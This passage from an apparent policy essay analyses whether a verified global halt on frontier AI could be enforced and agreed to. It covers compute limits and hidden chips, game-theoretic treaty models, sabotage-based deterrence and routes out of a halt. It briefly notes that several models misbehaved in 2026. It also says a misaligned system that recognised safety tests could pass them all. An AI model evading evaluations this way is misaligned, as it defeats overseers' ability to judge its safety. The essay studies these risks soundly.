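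If a ban cut work on frontier AI to 10% of today's level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress fell in proportion, a margin of 100 would last 42 years at *r* = 3, 26 years at *r* = 6 and 15 years at *r* = 20. At 1%, the lower end, each period would be ten times as long.

Progress may not fall in proportion to the number of researchers. A ban might deter the best researchers most, which would slow progress further. But those who remained could concentrate on the most promising ideas, and a single important discovery could remove much of the safety margin at once. A ban that applied only to human researchers might also do little if AI systems took over their work.

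Governments could also keep lowering the compute limit. To keep up with a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability, they would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in 2.6 years. This would outlaw more legitimate work and force inspectors to look for ever smaller sites.

### Where enforcement breaks first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which part of enforcement would fail first as the compute limit falls. Its principle is that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This requires watching the chips in monitored data centres, bringing all new chips into the system, and finding the chips that are already hidden. A policy's "enforcement breaking point" is the compute threshold at which the policy stops working.

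There is no obvious point at which monitoring known chips would stop working. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model in a registered data centre and the usual checks left inspectors unsure, the inspectors could cut the power. This works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000, though monitoring more sites costs more.

Governments can also still track each new chip and, if necessary, stop production, although a smuggler who diverts a shipment on its way to a data centre needs fewer chips as the limit falls. Small secret chip factories might eventually become possible, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that even then, a factory would be easier to find than a data centre just large enough to break the rules.

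Finding hidden chips is the task that fails. As sites get smaller, they use less power and need less unusual cooling equipment, so they look more like other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
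| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The lower limit for reliable satellite detection is therefore around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

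Sales records set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is still a lot, but those chips need not all be in the same place or belong to people with bad intentions.

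At *r* = 6, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after 1.3 years and 1,000 after 2.6 years. Its site would shrink from one that is hard to hide to one that resembles a hospital. But if governments tracked all new chips from the beginning, nobody could add to the hidden stock, and it would shrink as chips failed. Inspectors would therefore do best to search hardest at the start, when dangerous projects are still large. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips. If people could use these for dangerous training, tracking would be far harder.

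### The time to answer a secret advance

Detection helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how that time shrinks during a halt between two countries, one six months behind the other.

The follower does its own research and also picks up ideas from the leader. Gan calls this second source of progress diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a constant amount *a* a month. If the leader stops with a gap of *G*, the follower catches up after

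T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower has to make most of the final progress on its own. In Gan's full example, diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, and the follower takes 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

If both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the halt, which doubles its research capacity every year. A follower that secretly resumes development therefore catches up faster the longer the halt has lasted. Catching up takes 12 months if it resumes at the start of the halt, 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader has that long to respond, minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

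Gan then asks when both countries would choose to comply with a halt. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a halt.

With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p on average. This is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32%. If monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

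m × w ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a halt is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. By month 24, the monitoring needed for deterrence would lower each country's payoff by 1.8, so both would rather race.

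An agreement can last longer if it also requires both countries to do the same safety research and includes checks that they do. In the example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Complying is then worth about 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. A window of 5.4 months is enough, and cooperation can be sustained until month 25.5.

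Halving the cost of monitoring, without the extra safety research, shortens the necessary window to 3.4 months and extends cooperation to month 31.8. Deterrence does not fail then, because the planned halt lasts 36 months and a follower that cheated after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

### What the dates depend on

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot agree even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring.

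Gan's game also assumes much less danger than the scenario behind the rest of the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader would rather wait, so its threat to restart in response would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation would last only until month 10.4.

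Deterrence is also a low standard. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10% without paying for more monitoring, the leader would need a 41-month window, which it never has.

Gan also assumes that cheating is decisive once the follower passes the halted leader, which makes the agreement look more fragile. But in the example, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to gain a military advantage.

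Gan takes the growth of compute as given. If compute stopped growing, the follower would always need at least 12 months to catch up, and the window would no longer end the agreement. If compute grew half as fast, research capacity would take about 38 months to triple instead of 19, and tripling is roughly the increase that ends cooperation in the example. Research that let developers do more with the same compute would shorten the window again.

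Keeping track of chips would also help. In the model, the secret programme benefits from all of the growth in the country's research capacity. If new chips went only to monitored data centres, a secret programme could use only the chips it had hidden. A government could still seize the monitored chips and resume development openly. The other side would know at once, but the more chips that government had, the less time the other side would have to respond.

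### Which halts only delay and which could last

A halt that limits training runs but lets research and chip production continue only delays the danger. With a margin of 100, it would last about 1.5 years if *r* is 20 and 4.2 years if *r* is 3. Better inspections would not extend it by much, since a tenfold increase in the margin adds at most about two years.

Such a delay can still be worth having, depending on what happens afterwards. In Gan's model, a two-year halt with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish development then ends the danger for both. If each country still has to finish by itself, the same halt lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

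Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades if necessary. Such a halt is conceivable if governments restrict research by both people and AI systems tightly enough to keep *r* at or below about 1.17. They would also have to find most of the existing chips early and track every new one. To keep an open breakout from becoming easier each year, they would have to limit the total number of chips or be able to respond very quickly. No government has yet shown that it can enforce research limits this strict.

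Starting late would shorten the halt. If governments spent a year negotiating while *r* was 6, a margin of 100 would shrink to about 17. Even if *r* then fell to 1.17, the halt would last about 18 years instead of nearly 30.

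## Whether governments and companies would agree to stop

In the last example, a year of negotiation shortened the halt by about 12 years, assuming governments signed at the end of that year. Whether they would sign depends on what each government expects to gain by racing, how dangerous it thinks a race is, and whether it could catch a rival cheating.

### The race as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. Surviving as the winner is worth 10 to a country, surviving as the loser is worth 2, and extinction is worth 0. If both stop, each gets 6. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so surviving the race is also worth 6 on average. Let *p* be the chance that a race kills everyone. With *p* at 20%, the payoffs are:

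| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 6, B 6 | A 1.6, B 8 |
| A races | A 8, B 1.6 | A 4.8, B 4.8 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 4.8 each, although each would get 6 if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a halt is hopeless usually have something like it in mind.

The game changes if each side believes that winning would probably kill it too. A country that races alone gets 10(1 − p), which is less than 6 once *p* exceeds 40%. Above that, neither wants to race against a rival that has stopped. But if the rival is racing anyway, joining in still pays three times as much as stopping, however small both numbers are. Mutual stopping and mutual racing are then both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will stop with probability *s*, A should stop when

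s > 2(1 − p) / (3p).

| Chance that a race is fatal | Confidence A needs that B will stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 7% |

A country that was certain a race would be fatal could stop without any trust at all, since it would have nothing to lose.

Both sides have to believe the danger is high, however. Suppose A puts it at 90% and B at 10%. B will race whatever A does. A expects this and estimates its own payoff at 0.6 if it races and 0.2 if it stops, so it races too. One sceptical government is enough to keep the race going, so persuading the least worried party is more valuable than further alarming the others.

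Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, but in this game the second would have to add a lot of risk to change A's decision. If one racer alone brings a 50% chance of catastrophe, A should stay out only if joining would raise that chance above 83%.

A country that is ahead may also prefer racing to halting. If A has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 8.4(1 − *p*) to A and 3.6(1 − *p*) to B. With *p* at 20%, A gets 6.7 from an open race and 6 from a halt. Unless A put *p* above about 29%, it would refuse even an agreement that nobody could break. B would sign at any level of danger. A treaty could make up the difference by giving A more of the benefits, for example from selling existing AI systems.

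Now suppose the two are evenly matched again, with *p* at 20%, and A secretly resumes development during a halt. If B has probability *d* of noticing in time and racing too, cheating is worth 8(1 − d) + 4.8d to A. That is less than the 6 A gets from keeping the halt once *d* exceeds 62.5%. If detection were certain, neither could win by surprise, so they would be choosing between 6 each from halting and 4.8 each from racing. Good monitoring can therefore sustain a halt between countries that think a race would probably go well, but it doesn't deter a country in the lead that would rather race openly.

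### Deterrence by sabotage

B could also respond to a breakout by disabling A's project. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google CEO) and Alexandr Wang (then CEO of Scale AI) built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state might fear that a rival rushing to build superintelligence will succeed and dominate everyone else, or will lose control of what it built. Both fears give the state a motive to stop the project before it is finished. It could use spying, covert interference, open cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. If every major power knows that its own project is vulnerable to such measures, none has much to gain from rushing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are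 already more or less in this position. They want to make it more stable, for instance by making the likely steps of escalation clear in advance and by building data centres away from cities.

Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its project needs no treaty and very little trust, but the sabotage must be likely to succeed. In the game above, suppose that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up with 5, slightly less than the 6 it would have had by stopping. If its rival detects and disables the project with probability *x*, racing is worth 8 − 3*x*, so deterrence requires *x* to be above two thirds. An 80% chance of detecting the project and an 80% chance of then disabling it give a combined probability of 64%, which is slightly too low.

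The threat also needs a red line that both sides can recognise. Cold War deterrence could rest on an unmistakable event, the launch of a missile, but AI development has no obvious equivalent. The most promising candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves, fast enough to outpace people. But a company can automate its research gradually, mostly inside its own computers, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge when the process had gone too far.

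Poor visibility leads to mistaken attacks as well as missed projects. Suppose a rival attempts a breakout in 5% of years, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of real attempts but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About a third of its alarms would be genuine, so a government that acted on all of them would attack a law-abiding project about two times out of three.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, made visibility one of his main objections to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who later worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argues that the proposal needs substantial changes to meet the usual conditions for deterrence, including clearer red lines and better monitoring. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the nuclear parallel in *Seeking Stability in the Competition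 for AI Advantage* (2025). The parallel is weak in one respect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that is unsure can wait, because it only threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens a preventive attack and may lose the chance to act if it waits too long. In a crisis, it will therefore be tempted to strike early.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states have often lived with imperfect information and unclear red lines, and that critics should compare deterrence with the alternatives instead of with an ideal. This is a fair answer to anyone who would let the AI race continue, but it is less convincing against a treaty with inspections, which would provide much of the visibility that deterrence lacks. MIRI's draft treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of force, but its members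 would first agree on the limits, the evidence and the procedure.

Deterrence would also have to work every year against every state and company able to build a dangerous system. Because it does nothing to make such systems safe, the acute risk period would continue even if deterrence worked.

### Nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do, and they still accepted intrusive limits. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors live outside their missile factories. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce input that is hard to make. Inspectors can track chips as they track enriched uranium and plutonium, though chips are much more common and have many more ordinary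 uses.

Nuclear arms treaties could tolerate small violations in a way that a halt to AI development could not. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Hiding another 50 would have increased a side's deployed force by about 3% and changed nothing important. Under a halt, a single hidden AI project might be decisive, so inspectors would have to meet a far stricter standard. The Cold War treaties also left each side with enough weapons to deter the other, so neither had to rely on inspections for its survival.

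An earlier failure is a closer parallel to a halt. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. The leader was reluctant to disarm first, and the follower was reluctant to be inspected while behind. Neither problem is specific to nuclear weapons, and either could prevent an AI agreement.

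### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful case. Every country has joined, and they have phased out nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Some of its features would suit AI well. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply.

The incentives were much more favorable, though. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports official American estimates that cutting the chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country took part. The United States was therefore better off stopping whatever other countries did. Industry could also sell substitutes for the chemicals, whereas no substitute for more capable AI offers the same profits and military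 advantages.

Cheating on the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was easier to detect than a secret AI training run would be, because other countries can measure the chemicals in the atmosphere, where a training run leaves no trace. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. Much of the increase was traced to eastern China through air measurements, and emissions there then fell.

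### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

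The convention had no inspections, so it is poor evidence about a treaty with inspections. But it is useful evidence about whistleblowers. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, said the organisation employed about 30,000 people. Suppose only 300 of them understood its purpose. If each had a 2% chance a year (the illustrative figure used earlier for a secret AI project) of telling the outside world, there would have been about 90 reports in 15 years. Western governments got no such report from a senior insider until Pasechnik's. A closed state can evidently keep far more people quiet than the 2% figure implies.

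AI development, like biological weapons work, can also be disguised to some extent. A vaccine plant resembles a weapons plant, and a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are computing. The main difference is that many countries can make fermenters but very few can make advanced AI chips, which makes most AI development harder to hide. Algorithmic research is the exception, and is about as easy to hide as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

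### What companies have promised

Companies face the same game on a shorter timescale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the game, in which stopping alone brings the worst payoff short of extinction. It also means Anthropic would keep going when the race is closest, which is when companies are least cautious.

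Companies have nonetheless paused when their own systems misbehaved. Besides the OpenAI pauses described earlier, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). These decisions set the companies back, but only slightly. At the recent rate of progress, Epoch AI's index rises about half a point in two weeks. The pauses show some willingness to stop and repair a visible fault, but they are hardly any evidence that a company would give up its competitive position.

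In September 2026, two months after the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to his own company's delay of a model.

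The step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted is the easiest of the three, because a company can host evaluators without training any less. It could still matter later, because embedded evaluators would let each company see whether the others were keeping a promise to slow down, as the game requires. The second step is the first that requires a sacrifice, and neither company has firmly promised to slow down by any particular amount. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal unless a government permits it.

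### What the American government has agreed to

On September 29, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor for each company and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could make companies more careful, but it does not limit what they build.

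Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI development. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also says people have to watch it carefully. His administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.

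Some people in Congress and the industry oppose this. In an essay published on November 22, Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In the game's terms, Wang and Ansari put *p* high, but American policy currently follows the president's estimate, which is low.

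### The talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to start talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He left chip export restrictions out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

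Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in Washington a few days later. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* adds that the White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology SI.

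Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained what counts as an incident. One investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Bessent wants each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements leave unclear what happens after a warning. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), wanted the two sides to decide in the next round which events each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

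Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

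VOA notes that Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI appears in no written statement from their talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. A narrower commitment by Joe Biden and Xi in 2024, to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, did appear in the White House's written account of their meeting. In any case, a rule about military decisions would not restrict the training of more capable systems.

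The summit was separate from the AI dialogue that Bessent leads with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two sides set the next round of that dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). On November 24, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the round as upcoming. So far there is no official confirmation that the round took place, and no published result. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

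### From an incident channel to a halt

A verified halt needs much more than an incident channel. It needs a limit on development, a register of chips, inspectors who can check both, and an agreed response to violations. The two governments have announced none of these. In the six stages that Scher and colleagues describe, secure communication belongs to the second, and nothing stops until the fourth. The two governments do not even track chips jointly, which is part of the first stage. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected. In the same Straits Times article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

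The channel could still prevent a different kind of disaster. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure without anyone's orders, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither government currently has a clear way to reassure the other. Such reassurance would also make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous, because the two governments could resolve some false alarms by telephone.

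Over a longer period, reports of real incidents might also change how dangerous each government thinks the race is. 玉渊谭天 argues that without a duty to report, nobody can collect enough cases to understand how the risks develop. Shared cases could bring the two estimates of *p* closer together, and a halt is much easier to agree on if both are high. Incident reports would not reveal a breakout, because each government decides what to report about its own systems.

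## Ways out of a long halt: alignment research, enhanced humans and brain emulation

Even if governments agree to a halt and it holds, it ends the acute risk period only if people use the time to make advanced AI safe. They could rely on ordinary alignment research, raise or create more capable researchers, or run copies of human brains on computers. Some of these routes would take decades, during which people would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured.

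### Alignment research without a deadline

During a halt, researchers would have plenty of time but would lack the systems they most need to understand. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates safety research done before AGI exists from research done afterwards. Before AGI, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theories and design methods that seem likely to work on stronger ones. They cannot test much of this work because nobody knows which algorithms AGI will use, so Bostrom expects only moderate progress.

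Once the system exists, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, while researchers run it under tight restrictions and look for ways it can fail. He then expects about a year of fairly fast progress, several years at roughly the original pace, and finally slow, fundamental research. These phases are assumptions in a model, but having the real system would almost certainly help.

An early halt therefore stops development before the most productive phase. With a late halt, a dangerous system already exists and someone could steal it. As a middle way, a coalition could halt early, spend years studying existing models, then build slightly stronger systems in a guarded facility and study each one at length before building the next.

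Researchers have a lot to study in existing models. Several misbehaved seriously in 2026, so researchers can check whether a proposed method would have prevented real failures. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep running these models and training small new ones. But alignment research can also make AI more capable. For example, learning how a model forms plans may show researchers how to make it plan better. Inspectors would have to allow research into how models work while preventing improvements to their capabilities, and the same experiment often involves both.

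Nobody knows how long the research would take. MIRI gave up on its own research push after about three years, which is discouraging but is weak evidence about what a much larger field could do in thirty years.

### Who would declare the problem solved

In Bostrom's model, a system's probability of failing each safety test equals its probability of causing a catastrophe. Such tests quickly expose a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since systems with those risks pass each test 90% and 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, testers would need about 300 passes in a row. The tests would also have to be independent, and a misaligned system that recognised them could pass them all.

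Testing alone is therefore unlikely to settle whether the system is safe. Researchers would also need a theory of why it is safe, and they disagree about alignment so deeply that some would probably reject any theory the others accepted.

The final decision to end the halt would be political. If it fell to a body like the draft treaty's Executive Council, which works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. Either could also leave the treaty if it no longer wanted to wait. Bostrom notes that the value of safety tests depends on whether the results can change what decision-makers do. After twenty years of a costly halt, a government might badly want to hear that the problem was solved.

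### Selecting and editing embryos

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. If the score explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ between people, choosing the best of *n* embryos raises the expected IQ by roughly

gain = 15 × i(n) × √(R²/2).

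Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws lies above the average (1.54 for ten draws). The formula divides by two because siblings differ less genetically than strangers. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the differences in IQ, the gain is about 5 points.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) had calculated an upper end of about 11.5 points for choosing the best of ten embryos and about 19 for the best of 100, if scientists could predict the genetic contribution almost perfectly.

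Small gains in average IQ greatly increase the number of exceptional people. Among 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 135 would score above 145. Raising the average by 2.5 points would increase that to about 230, and raising it by 10 points to about 980. But Arbital counts enhancement as a pivotal act only if the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone else alive, which would take far more than choosing among ten embryos.

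Editing might achieve that. If each edit added 0.3 IQ points, which is a lot for a common variant, a gain of 30 points would take 100 edits, and nobody has safely made that many in a human embryo. Another method would be to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, select among the resulting embryos, and repeat the process in the laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points, but the technique is still in development. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares such approaches in a table but stresses that the numbers are made up.

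Even a method that worked today would take decades to help. If couples conceived the first selected children in 2030, those children would be 25 in 2055. A 30-year halt that began in 2027 would end in 2057, leaving them two years for research.

### Why some alignment researchers favour enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI but apparently also want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. This fits Yudkowsky's premise that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superhuman system. Without a chance to learn from failure, researchers would have to recognise a bad idea before anyone tries it, and he does not trust today's researchers to do that.

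*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) asks whether intelligence enhancement would raise or lower the risk from AI. Tsvibt believes it would lower the risk, but published his reasoning partly to invite counterarguments. The obvious counterargument is that brilliant people can also work on making AI more powerful, and during a halt they would be valuable recruits for a secret project. Enhanced people might also come to want different things from everyone else.

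*SFF's HSEE grant round*, a post about funding enhancement research, favours reproductive genetics because it is likely to work and can reduce the risk of disease. According to the post, though, this approach helps only future children and is harder to improve by trial and error than engineering methods.

Geneticists have raised more basic objections. Karavani and colleagues found that in most large families, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest. In *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (2021), Turley and colleagues warned that the scores predict less well within families and for people without European ancestry, and that selecting for one trait can worsen another. For example, an embryo chosen for educational attainment may have a higher risk of bipolar disorder. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy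 called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing.

These objections count strongly against relying on present-day embryo selection. They are weaker against a research programme lasting decades, since larger studies could improve the scores. But parents would still be taking risks on behalf of children who cannot consent, and a government that needed alignment researchers might pressure both the parents and the children.

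Adults could use brain-computer interfaces, which would avoid the wait for a new generation. Existing implants help paralysed people control computers, but nobody has shown that one makes a healthy person more intelligent. Implanted electrodes usually record at most 1,000 of the human brain's about 86 billion neurons at a time, and inserting them damages tissue (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). According to an *FAQ* on weaker forms of enhancement, a key difficulty with any method is finding good reason to think that it increases general intelligence.

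### How to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a brain's internal workings on a computer, as well as its owner's behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

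Scientists would first record how neurons behave in living brains. They would then preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices and trace every neuron and its connections. This destroys the brain. Finally, they would use both kinds of data to build a working model and test whether it responded as a real brain does.

Mapping has made the most progress. In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* ("The map of a fly's brain now runs DOOM"). A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons. Schons puts the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 in the 1980s and $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping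 a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion if human neurons cost no more to map than those of small animals.

A map of a brain's structure does not show how each neuron behaves. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, cover half of them for a few minutes. Nobody can yet reliably infer the missing behaviour from the structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs. Researchers in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but they guessed most of the wiring from a coarse scan, and simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

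Learning may be the hardest part of brain emulation. The sceptical post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which includes rough estimates made with the AI system Claude, points out that most current models keep the connections between neurons fixed. An emulation with fixed connections could think for seconds or minutes but not form new memories, so it would be useless as a researcher. If scientists got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulated person might change as people do after long-term drug use.

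### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In Arbital's example, a limited AI system scans fifty human researchers and runs the emulations at 10,000 times normal speed. Together they do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year, and each can do a decade of thinking in under nine hours.

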